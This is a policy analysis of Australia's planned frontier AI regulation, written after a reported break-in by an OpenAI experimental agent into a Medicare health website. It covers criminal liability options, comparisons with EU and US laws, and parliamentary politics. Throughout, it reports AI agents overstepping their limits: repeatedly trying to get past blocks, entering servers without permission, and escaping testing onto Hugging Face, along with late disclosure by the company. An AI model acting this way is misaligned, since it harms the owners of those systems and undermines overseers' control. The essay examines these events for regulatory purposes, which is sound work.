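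Albanese said on 24 September that the inquiry into the breach would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution. By 10 November, The Guardian was reporting that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny, which gave no reason.

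A reporter asked Albanese that day whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. He did not answer directly, according to Information Age, and he did not say whether the June incident would have breached his proposed laws. The government should explain this, because the case for new offences depends on how existing ones fall short.

The lack of intention is the most likely explanation, but the limited harm, the evidence held overseas or OpenAI's decision to report the breach itself could also have deterred prosecutors. The Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions decides independently of ministers whether to prosecute, and must consider both the prospects of a conviction and the public interest.

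The Australian Federal Police (AFP) would normally help gather evidence for such a case. According to International Comparative Legal Guide's *Business Crime 2026* (2026), the AFP generally joins federal investigations that need police powers, such as the power to execute search warrants. Neither the AFP nor the government appears to have announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI, and the AFP was not on the published list of agencies that conducted the review. Its only known role is in the consultation on recommendation 8, which concerns future law.

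There is no time limit for charging a company under section 478.1, so new evidence could still lead to a charge. If convicted, OpenAI could be fined at most A$198,000 for a single offence, less than it was spending every half-day in October to search its old records.

### The two options in recommendation 8

Recommendation 8 is for the Attorney-General's Department to consider options for reforming the criminal law "to improve AI safety". The department could recommend one, both or neither of the two options below.

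One option is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". This would build on the six planned duties, probably by reserving prosecution for the worst breaches and leaving the rest to civil penalties. The review does not define "egregious". Obvious examples would be deleting logs after a break-in, lying to an independent evaluator or knowingly hiding an incident.

This option has the advantage that prosecutors would not have to link the agent's behaviour to a person's state of mind. They would only have to prove how people responded to it, and a decision to conceal a report is usually recorded in emails. The Code already has a similar crime in section 474.33, which applies to internet and hosting companies that fail to tell the AFP about certain violent material they become aware of. On the public facts, OpenAI would probably not have committed an egregious breach in June,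 although its 29-day delay after 12 August might have broken a reporting deadline.

The other option is a stand-alone "failure to prevent" offence. A developer would be guilty if its model's conduct caused harm and the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. This offence would come much closer to covering the Medicare breach. It would not matter that nobody at OpenAI wanted the agent to break in, because the trial would be about whether the company should have stopped it.

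Prosecutors could then ask why an experimental agent had live internet access, whether it needed that access, and why no alarm went off when it kept trying to get past blocks. OpenAI has since given such models stored copies of web pages, which suggests safer methods were practical. OpenAI could reply that it learned this from the incidents. A court should judge the company's precautions by what developers knew in June, before the Hugging Face intrusion made the danger obvious.

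The law would also need to define "harmful conduct". Albanese called the direct implications of the June breach minor, so a threshold based on serious damage could exclude the incident that prompted the reform. But if harm meant anything unwelcome, a company could face a criminal trial because its chatbot was rude. Parliament could limit the offence to conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it intentionally. That would cover breaking into a server, whatever the agent's purpose.

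The wording is aimed at developers, so a business that uses someone else's model does not seem to be covered. It is less clear whether a developer would be responsible when a criminal misuses its model. "Harmful conduct" could include an attack that a customer told the model to carry out, and the developer would then have to take reasonable steps to prevent misuse by customers as well as mistakes by the model.

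### What foreign bribery can teach

Australia has had a failure-to-prevent offence for foreign bribery, section 70.5A of the Code, since September 2024. Companies that win contracts abroad often use local middlemen, and an executive who avoids asking how a middleman won the contract is hard to convict of bribery. The newer offence makes that ignorance much less useful. Division 70 also contains the ordinary offence of bribing a foreign official, which works together with the rules in Part 2.5, according to Legal 500's *Bribery & Corruption* (2026).

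*Failure to Prevent Bribery of a Foreign Public Official*, a guide for defendants, explains that a company can commit the offence when an associate pays a bribe for the company's profit or gain. An associate can be an employee, a contractor, a subsidiary or anyone else who performs services for the company. Prosecutors do not have to prove the company knew about the bribe. The company can defend itself by proving it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

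| | Foreign bribery | The suggested AI offence |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what does the harm | A human associate or another company | An AI model |
| Conduct to prove | Bribery, including the intent to influence an official | "Harmful conduct", still undefined |
| Benefit to the company | The associate acted for its profit or gain | None mentioned |
| Precautions | The company must prove adequate procedures | "Reasonable steps"; who must prove them is undecided |
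| Maximum penalty | The greater of 100,000 penalty units (at least A$33 million) and three times the benefit, or 10% of annual turnover if a court cannot work out the benefit | Not set |

No company appears to have been convicted under section 70.5A so far. This is weak evidence of whether the law works, because it applies only to conduct after it began and bribery investigations take years. Britain's version took effect in July 2011, and the first conviction came in December 2015, when the construction consultancy Sweett Group pleaded guilty. Such a law may mainly affect companies that tighten their procedures and never reach court.

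The analogy with AI is good in one important way, because in both cases the company chooses who or what acts for it, decides how closely to supervise, and holds most of the records. A failure-to-prevent offence gives the company a reason to check what is done on its behalf, whereas liability that depends on what it knew gives it a reason not to.

But a bribery prosecution starts with a crime by a person. The middleman intended to influence an official, so the court has to decide only whether the company is liable for that crime. An AI agent cannot commit a crime, so an AI offence would have to define the wrong without relying on an underlying crime, and the company could be the only possible defendant.

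The requirement of profit or gain does not suit AI agents well either. A company can win a contract by paying a bribe, but OpenAI gained almost nothing from unpublished files about a statistics website. Parliament would have to drop the requirement or accept that training a better model is a gain in itself.

Companies also know roughly what anti-bribery procedures involve, such as checking middlemen, controlling payments and training staff. The Attorney-General's Department published guidance before the offence took effect. There is much less agreement about how to keep an experimental agent out of other people's computers, and precautions that were reasonable in June may look careless a year later.

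The burden of proof may matter most in court. The review's wording makes the failure to take reasonable steps part of the AI offence, so prosecutors might have to prove that failure beyond reasonable doubt using records held by the company. Under the bribery model, the company would have to prove that its precautions were good enough. This is a heavy demand on a criminal defendant, but the developer has the logs and the engineers who can explain them.

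Work safety law may be a better model. When a badly guarded machine injures a worker, the legal question is whether the employer did what was reasonably practicable to prevent the injury, not what the machine intended. Courts have applied that standard to many kinds of equipment without a complete list of precautions.

The department could also consider a smaller reform, which would make negligence enough for an AI developer to commit a computer offence. Part 2.5 already lets a court look at a company's conduct as a whole, including poor supervision, even when no single employee was negligent. Under the Code, carelessness counts as negligence only if it is bad enough to merit criminal punishment. That test would protect a company that made an ordinary mistake, but it might also protect OpenAI from conviction for what happened in June.

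### Should executives be liable?

Tony Burke, the Home Affairs Minister, defended changing the criminal law by saying that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The gun comparison suits an agent that can hack. People who handle guns have to check whether they are loaded, and failing to check is no excuse. But the argument depends on what developers knew, so it is much stronger against a company that gives an unmonitored agent live internet access now than against one that did so in early June, before this year's best-known incidents became public.

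Toby Walsh, the AI researcher who criticised the government's plans in February, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable. His reason is that the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". The A$198,000 maximum fine supports this criticism of present law, but the argument is less convincing against a fine linked to turnover, which Parliament could make as large as it liked. The better argument for personal liability is that shareholders pay a company's fine, while the executive who decided to skip a safeguard may lose nothing.

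Neither option in recommendation 8 mentions executives. The penalties for egregious breaches could apply to individuals if Parliament chose, but the failure-to-prevent offence refers to "the company". Work safety law again offers a precedent, because company officers have a personal duty to exercise due diligence and can go to prison for the most reckless breaches.

The first problem with personal criminal liability is unclear standards. It is unfair to imprison someone for not taking a step that nobody had identified as necessary. Companies might also respond by making a junior safety manager legally responsible without giving them the power to stop a project. Parliament could reduce both risks by limiting personal liability to executives who knowingly ignored a written requirement or a specific warning. If an engineer reported that agents were breaking into websites and an executive kept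 them running, it would be clear what "reasonable steps" required.

Criminal liability could also discourage disclosure. If reporting the June break-in had exposed OpenAI's chief executive to prison, the company's lawyers would have had a strong reason to advise silence. The law could reduce this risk by protecting people who report and by punishing concealment more severely than the original failure. Investigations would also be harder because individuals in Australia, unlike companies, can generally refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them.

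Extradition is the most practical obstacle. Most of the executives concerned live in the United States, whose treaty with Australia generally allows extradition only for conduct punishable by more than a year in prison in both countries. Ordinary hacking would qualify, but a new Australian offence of failing to control an AI model might have no American equivalent. Australia could still charge an executive and wait for them to visit. Kwon came to Sydney voluntarily in October to answer the committee's questions, but would probably have stayed in California if there had been a risk of arrest.

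## How does the plan compare with laws in the European Union and the United States?

The companies that Australia wants to regulate already face laws elsewhere. The European Union has imposed duties on developers of the most powerful AI models since August 2025, California has done so since January 2026, and New York's law is due to start on 1 January 2027. Even so, Albanese and colleagues promised a "world-leading" framework in July, and White quotes Albanese on 10 November describing the chance to make Australia "a global leader in this space".

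Australia's bill is not due until 2027, too late for the country to be first. But Albanese's July claim was also about breadth. He said Australia would be the first country to put AI issues, from energy and copyright to schools and defence, into "a single, national framework", Computer Weekly reported. The claim about breadth is stronger, although the EU's AI Act already makes developers adopt a copyright policy and document the energy they use, and South Korea's AI Basic Act has combined industry support with safety duties since January 2026. A broad framework could still be weak on safety, so a better test is whether the six Australian duties would do anything that existing laws don't.

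### The three laws

The AI Act sets some duties for every developer of a general-purpose model and more for those whose models pose "systemic risk". Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists the extra duties: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and securing both the model and the hardware it runs on. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is just as capable.

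A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out detailed steps for meeting these duties. Companies may sign it or show in another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, but not the duties for general-purpose models.

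California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers of such models with annual revenue above US$500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. Smaller frontier developers must still report the most serious incidents and publish basic information about new models.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that made it similar to California's law. New York's law kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's and a higher fine for repeat violations. The state is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

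Federal politicians have tried to override state laws like these. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them, so the American laws are a less stable model for Australia than the European law.

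| | Australia (plan) | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia; **threshold blank** | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above US$500 million | Much the same as California |
| Published framework | Required; **contents blank** | The Code requires a framework, which goes to the regulator; the company publishes a summary where needed | Required | Required |
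| Incident deadline | "Rapid"; **number of hours or days blank** | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Companies must allow it; **timing and terms blank** | Usually required by the Code, with exceptions | Not required; companies disclose how far they used outsiders | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | **Blank** | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million, then US$3 million for later violations |
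| Enforcing body | A new regulator; **not yet created** | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| In force | **Blank** | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Quill, the invented developer that gives its model away and earns nothing, would escape most of California's duties however powerful its model was. The European Act would still cover it, because the Act's concessions for open-source models don't extend to those that pose systemic risk. A revenue test is a sensible way to spare small companies paperwork, but an agent's ability to break into a website doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

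### Would any of them have caught the Medicare breach?

California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly. The definition covers tampering with a model's weights or losing control of a model, but only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than US$1 billion in damage.

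OpenAI's agent hurt nobody and did little damage, so California law would probably not have required OpenAI to report what happened. New York requires reports within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but it defines an incident similarly, so the shorter deadline would probably not have helped.

The European rules come closer. The Act's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, such as a death or the serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and it mentions cyberattacks. OpenAI's security team had a record of the break-in on 12 August. Five days from then would have been 17 August, 24 days before the company emailed Services Australia. OpenAI could have argued that viewing health statistics was not serious, and that the server was in Australia. Any report would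 also have gone to EU authorities in Brussels, and the Australian government might not have heard about it.

Australia could lead on incident reporting. The review's third recommendation mentions misaligned behaviour and sets no minimum level of harm, so a law based on it could cover incidents that the three foreign laws miss. White reported that Tony Burke said on 10 November that reporting should happen "immediately" when AI "goes rogue". Those phrases wouldn't work in a statute, but they suggest a broader duty than California's.

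Parliament could easily lose this advantage in drafting. If officials copy California's definition because it is already written, Australia's reporting law will not cover the incident that led to it.

### Before a model is released

California's law covers the internal use of models most extensively. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

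That improves on rules that begin when a product goes on sale, but the word "catastrophic" still limits its scope. A developer could write an honest summary every quarter without mentioning that an agent had tried several ways to get into a statistics website. Australia has promised security controls at "all stages of development and deployment", so far without such a limit.

In California, a company that ignores its own published framework breaks the law, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. Australia has left open whether the same would apply there. California's law also lists subjects that every framework must address, including cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, and Australian drafters could adopt that list almost unchanged.

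Australia could also adopt California's protection for whistleblowers. The law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. None of the six duties in Australia's plan is similar. Whistleblower protection would be useful in a case like the Medicare breach, which OpenAI did not disclose for weeks, but California's version would not have covered an employee who reported that breach, because it is limited to catastrophic dangers.

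### Is outside evaluation compulsory anywhere?

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk but allows them to do it themselves. The Code expects signatories to bring in independent evaluators as well, unless the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could become important.

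When a large developer releases a new model, California requires it to disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators. The developer can lawfully report that it used none, and the disclosure can at most embarrass it.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, if a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies or if the model may pose a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model for these evaluations. This power may matter more than the Code. Australian officials have said that the AI Safety Institute would do the testing, according to Information Age. Australia's duty to "allow" evaluation would be stronger than anything in the two American laws if it came with a power like the Commission's. Without one, a company could agree to an evaluation in principle and then argue for months about which model the Institute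 may see.

Penalties differ even more. The maximum European fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). A company with turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A large developer would hardly notice a single US$1 million fine in California, though it might well care about the lawsuit and the publicity.

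### Europe's first test

The European Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models during their first year. On 2 August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explained these powers a few days before they took effect.

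Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the Commission had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether they run the models in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

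Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office judged insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). This is a good argument for giving an Australian regulator the power to demand records, because a company that volunteers documents chooses which ones to leave out.

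On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that report but adds that the Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

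Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not opened a formal case or found that anybody had broken the law. That is not especially slow for a regulator dealing with a new law and two well-resourced companies. But if the cases open in January, about six months will have passed since the break-in at Hugging Face, and any fine will take much longer. Australia's regulator will have far fewer people than the Commission and will probably be no faster.

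### Is research exempt?

The main legal obstacle in Europe is that both companies' agents escaped during testing. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company puts it on the market or into service, so some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the incidents at all. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

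The Commission's guidelines give its view some support. They define a model's life as starting with the main training run and including the developer's later work on that model. If an experimental agent is derived from a model that OpenAI already sells in Europe, the Commission could argue that OpenAI had to manage the risks of both. OpenAI's test before the Hugging Face break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's notice of 24 July, so the exemption may apply more clearly to one than the other.

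The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but this exclusion may not cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory onto somebody else's server. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, and an escaped agent is not obviously taking part in a planned trial.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warned researchers that the Act's exemptions don't cover all their work and that it can apply to people working outside Europe. The paper is about researchers in general and doesn't settle the dispute over OpenAI and Anthropic, but it shows that the exemptions' limits were a known problem a year before the agents got out.

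The companies' argument also has some merit. Legislators exempted research so that scientists could experiment without first proving to an official that their work was safe, and a university team studying a small model poses little danger. That reasoning is much weaker when an experiment can reach the internet. The agent in the Medicare portal used an unreleased model that was still in training and evaluation, so a European-style exemption in the Australian bill would give OpenAI its best defence. Parliament could limit the exemption to research in which the model cannot reach systems outside the company.

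### Shared reporting standards

The government asked that the rapid review inform Australia's work on common international standards for reporting AI safety incidents. In September, Albanese said that further hacks of government websites had reinforced the need for global standards, according to The Queenslander's *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026).

A shared standard would have to define at least what counts as an incident, what goes in the first notice, and which office in each country receives it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which includes Australia, covered some of this in a common reporting framework published in 2025. The framework lists 29 items of information, seven of them mandatory. Governments could agree to use it, but it does not itself require companies to report.

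Governments also need permission to pass reports on to each other. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an agreement that protects it. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, so Australian officials could not get copies that way. Australia could start negotiating sharing agreements now, without waiting for its own bill. This would make it more likely to hear about incidents that companies had reported only to the Commission.

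Australia's closest partnership on these matters is with its Five Eyes allies. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reported their joint warning in June that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". The statement advised governments and businesses to prepare but set no rules for AI developers. The other four countries depend on the United States, where most of the companies concerned are based, so a Five Eyes agreement on incident reporting would be more useful to Australia than an agreement with almost anyone else. It would also be harder to reach while the US government is trying to overturn state laws.

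### Copy a law or write a new one?

Australia would gain a lot from copying these laws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already prepare frameworks and risk assessments for other governments, and could send much of the same material to Australia at little extra cost. A small regulator could rely on European guidance for hard questions instead of writing its own. Companies would also struggle to call a duty unreasonable if they already met it in Europe, and Australia needs such arguments because it has few customers to offer them.

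The European Act also requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it to deal with the AI Office on the company's behalf. A named representative in Australia would give the regulator someone to send a notice to, though it would not prevent every dispute like X's earlier one with the eSafety Commissioner over a notice addressed to Twitter.

Copying a whole law would be a mistake, however. The American laws define an incident in a way that leaves out the Medicare breach, and the European one comes with a dispute about research that the Commission has not yet won. The AI Act is also very large, and most of it deals with products and uses that the November plan does not cover.

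Australia should probably copy the parts of these laws where being different gains nothing. For example, it hardly matters whether Australia's computation threshold is 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, as long as companies can use a calculation they have already done and the regulator can add a capable model that falls below the threshold. The same goes for the contents of a framework and the form for reporting an incident.

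Australia should write its own rules on what companies must report and on models in training, because the foreign laws are weakest there. OpenAI would then have to report events to Australia that it doesn't have to report to California. The extra work would be small if Australia used the international form and added a question, such as whether an agent entered a computer system without permission. California's law lets officials accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal rules are equivalent. An Australian regulator could reduce duplication further by accepting a report written for the EU, provided the EU's rules were equivalent and the report reached both regulators at the same time.

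## Who supports the plan, who objects, and can it pass Parliament?

The Labor government has to get its bill through a Senate it does not control. Unions backed the plan on the day Albanese announced it, and OpenAI had already said it would welcome mandatory reporting. The Coalition (the Liberal and National parties, now in opposition) and the Greens hold the votes that matter most. Both criticised the AI Standards in July, before the government had added a regulator and six safety duties.

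### The supporters

The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), which represents most of the country's unions, gave the plan its warmest welcome. In *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, the ACTU says unions have campaigned for AI legislation and a regulator since 2024. It wants significant penalties, and protections in place before anyone trains a frontier model in Australia. It called the Medicare breach "ample evidence we can’t trust these companies to regulate themselves".

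The ACTU also linked the plan to jobs. On the same day, Qantas announced that it would cut and outsource 850 jobs as it stepped up its use of AI, and the ACTU mentioned earlier sackings at the banks NAB and ANZ and at the design software company Canva. But none of the six duties would have affected those decisions, because an airline that replaces staff with software is not a frontier AI company, and the software may be working as its developer intended. Unions will have to pursue job losses through workplace law or persuade Parliament to give the regulator a much wider role.

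The Australian Computer Society supports regulation but wants the government to set "clear capability requirements" for people who test high-risk models or investigate serious incidents, Information Age reported. Those requirements would be easy to add to a bill but harder to meet because so few people are qualified.

Before the 2025 election, Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns on AI safety, coordinated an open letter calling for an AI safety institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails. The government has since created the institute. The November plan would deliver part of the second request by setting mandatory standards for AI developers, but not for the businesses that use their models.

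OpenAI's support is limited. Jason Kwon welcomed mandatory reporting in October, when OpenAI had just apologised for reporting late and could hardly oppose it, but that does not commit the company to outside evaluation on the regulator's terms or to a new criminal offence. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the Australian government since, according to The Straits Times, it is involved in building a huge data centre on the edge of Sydney.

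Other technology companies have responded mainly to the parliamentary committee's final report. In Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*, several industry leaders called the report's recommendations a solid start if the government acts on them. Charlie Farah of the analytics company Qlik welcomed the attention to data governance. The article also quotes the accounting software company Xero and the security company Huntress. None of these three companies builds frontier models, so they can support strict rules for frontier developers with little effect on their own businesses.

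Toby Walsh, the AI researcher who wants executives to face criminal liability, thinks politicians have been too gentle. After Kwon's hearing, he wrote that it was "disappointing that the committee didn’t lob a few harder questions". The Liberal senator Jonno Duniam later demanded to know why Walsh had not sent the committee any questions (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*). Sending some would have helped, but it is the committee's job to prepare for a witness.

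### What the Coalition and the Greens wanted in July

Opposition Leader Angus Taylor argued in July that the new Office of AI would hinder AI adoption, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026). He also accused Albanese of wrapping the technology's benefits in bureaucracy. The regulator would have powers to penalise companies, which gives Taylor further grounds to object.

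However, the Coalition has left itself room to support the security duties. When a Senate committee recommended an AI law in 2024, Liberal senators McGrath and Reynolds argued in their *Dissenting report* that AI policy should protect cyber security, national security and democratic institutions without limiting the opportunities AI offers. Rules against AI agents breaking into government servers fit that description quite well.

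The Greens had nearly the opposite complaint. Senator David Shoebridge said the Office of AI lacked statutory powers, SBS News reported. The Nightly's *Australia’s new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies* adds that Shoebridge feared Labor would favour large technology companies and called for an independent AI regulator. Albanese has now promised a statutory regulator, which meets much of that demand, but he has not promised that it will be independent of ministers. The Greens can still bargain for that independence.

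Labor has also changed its position. In July, assistant technology minister Andrew Charlton said the government would pursue AI safety "through every relevant agency and regulator". Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), published on the independent MP's website, contrasts this approach with relying on a single agency. In November, the government announced a dedicated regulator. It can combine the two approaches, because existing regulators would still handle harms such as discrimination, but it needs to explain which regulator is responsible for what.

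### Too slow, or too narrow?

The plan will not bind any company before 2027, and frontier models improve noticeably every few months. Parliament can move quickly when both large parties agree. In November 2024 it passed the ban on social media accounts for under-16s about a week after the government introduced the bill. The ban took effect a year later because companies and the regulator needed time to prepare. The AI bill could easily follow the same pattern, with obligations starting in 2028.

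Rushing the bill would be risky because the government has yet to decide what counts as a frontier company or which incidents companies must report. It could better answer the objection by securing some of the benefit early. It could ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to agree now to report any break-in by their agents to a named contact at ASD within 72 hours. The agreement would have no legal force, but a company that had publicly welcomed mandatory reporting would find it awkward to refuse. The bill could also start the reporting duty before the others, because companies need much less preparation to report an incident than to give evaluators access to their laboratories.

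The criticism that the plan is too narrow is harder to answer. The six duties leave out most everyday harms, which the government says it is handling separately through the priorities Wells and colleagues published in July. This is sensible in principle, because a consumer regulator knows more about misleading prices than an AI safety inspector would. But Fraser pointed out that several of those promises were already years old, and if the government still hasn't kept them when the safety bill passes, the critics will have been right.

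### Would companies leave, or keep their best models away?

MLex's *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026) reports that Albanese told the Business Council of Australia on 25 August that he wanted investment in frontier AI and large data centres for training it, but that Australia must protect its social licence. He had argued in July that national standards would "enhance our appeal to international investors". Clear rules can attract investors who fear a sudden change of policy, but strictness alone does not, and the plan is still far from clear.

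The government also needs the investment for its economic plans. The Queenslander described Labor as relying on AI to lift productivity and restrain inflation. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. It recommended pausing the 2024 guardrails until reviews had identified gaps in existing law.

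That was a better argument against the guardrails than it is against the November plan. Most of the gain would come from ordinary businesses using AI, which the six duties, unlike the guardrails, would not cover. If a frontier developer needed 50 people for compliance, at A$300,000 each, it would spend A$15 million a year. That is about 0.2% of the A$7 billion or so that OpenAI and the Australian company NextDC expect to spend building their planned Sydney data centre. The staffing figure is invented, but it could be several times too low without changing the decision to build. Electricity prices, planning delays and copyright law seem more likely to change it.

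A company could invest in a data centre and still withhold its newest model from Australian customers. Earlier technology rules offer some evidence on this.

| Rule | What the company did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's news bargaining law, 2021 | Google threatened to withdraw its search engine, and Facebook blocked news | Google stayed; Facebook restored news after about a week, once the government agreed to amend the bill |
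| An Italian privacy order, 2023 | OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy | It returned after about four weeks with new privacy information and controls |
| European privacy and competition rules, 2023 | Meta left the EU out of the launch of its social network Threads | Threads reached the EU about five months later |
| European competition law, 2024 | Apple held back its AI features from iPhones in the EU | They arrived about five months after the American launch |
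| European rules on data, 2024 | Meta did not license new Llama models that could interpret images to people and companies based in the EU | Text-only models remained available there |

These companies mostly delayed a product or withheld part of one, and several came back within months. Meta is an exception. It began blocking news in Canada in August 2023 in response to a law like Australia's, and the block was still in place two years later. Threats are more common than departures. In November 2026 Google warned that a separate Australian internet safety bill could cut under-18s off Gmail, iTnews reported. A warning made while politicians are still considering a bill is partly a negotiating position.

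Europe is an imperfect guide because the EU has about 450 million people and Australia has 27 million, so a company that tolerates an awkward law in Europe might not do so in Australia. The Queenslander noted that large technology companies had absorbed European privacy fines of around A$2 billion, but the European market was large enough to justify the expense.

However, the disputes in the table were about privacy, competition and payments to publishers, which affect how a company makes money from its product. Australia's six duties resemble safety work that frontier developers already do for Europe, so complying in Australia too should add little cost unless the government demands something unusual, such as its own tests before each release.

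Delaying a new model's release by even three months could weaken security. Tony Burke wants Australia to use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do, and defenders using an older model would be at a disadvantage against foreign criminals using the new one. Parliament can reduce this risk by accepting tests done for other governments and by limiting any power to stop a release to cases where the model has a specific, serious problem.

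### Could the plan become a pretext for wider state power?

A regulator that investigates AI agents would need records of what they did. After a model's release, those records can include customers' private conversations about their health, marriages and politics. Security agencies might also get the early access to new models that Parliament's AI committee proposed in October. They could use that access to check for dangers, or to find out how they could use the models themselves.

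Australians have reason to be wary because of a law Parliament passed in December 2018. It lets police and intelligence agencies require technology companies to help them access encrypted messages. Digital-rights groups objected that the powers were too broad and the safeguards too weak, but Parliament passed the bill on the last sitting day of the year, after Labor, then in opposition, dropped its proposed amendments.

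Ministers could also gain power through the duty to keep up with revised standards. In July, Albanese wanted flexibility to respond "without the bureaucracy having to contemplate every modification", according to the Broome Advertiser's *News and politics*. If the bill lets ministers rewrite the standards by regulation, a later government could add requirements that have little to do with safety, such as rules about what a chatbot may say about politicians.

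The objection is a good reason to limit the regulator's powers, but a poor reason to have no regulator. Developers already hold their customers' private conversations, and without a regulator nobody outside a company can check what its AI agents are doing. The bill could confine the regulator to records relevant to a suspected breach, require it to get a warrant for customers' conversations, and forbid it from passing them to police or intelligence agencies for other purposes. The bill could also rule out standards on lawful political speech.

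Either house of Parliament can normally disallow (cancel) a regulation if a member gives notice within 15 sitting days of its tabling. A government without a Senate majority therefore cannot rewrite the standards entirely on its own, unless the bill exempts them from disallowance. Senators worried about state power should check the bill for that exemption first.

### American companies and the American government

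In July, Albanese warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies", Information Age reported. The Nightly's *News and politics* called his attempt to push back against Wall Street, Silicon Valley and the US government "Sisyphean", meaning never-ending.

Collecting a fine from an American company would be legally difficult, but the federal government is a large customer and could also put pressure on companies that break the rules by refusing to buy their models. It could do this without a foreign court's help, or even the new bill.

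Retaliation by the United States could hurt Australia more than a company's refusal to comply. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) noted that the Medicare breach had increased scrutiny of technology relations between the two countries. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he thought discriminated against American companies. Limits on chips would be especially awkward for the Australian government because it wants many more data centres in the country.

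Such threats sometimes work. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. But a tax takes money directly from American companies, whereas the AI duties would mostly require safety work. Despite the August threat, Australia went ahead in December 2025 with its social media ban, which also fell mainly on American companies.

Australia's best defence would be to apply the duties equally to Chinese and European developers, and to show that California and New York already require much of the same work. That would probably persuade a trade lawyer but might not persuade a White House that is also trying to overturn the state laws. Australia would be safer acting alongside the EU, Britain or Canada, because Washington would find it harder to single out one country.

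### What voters think

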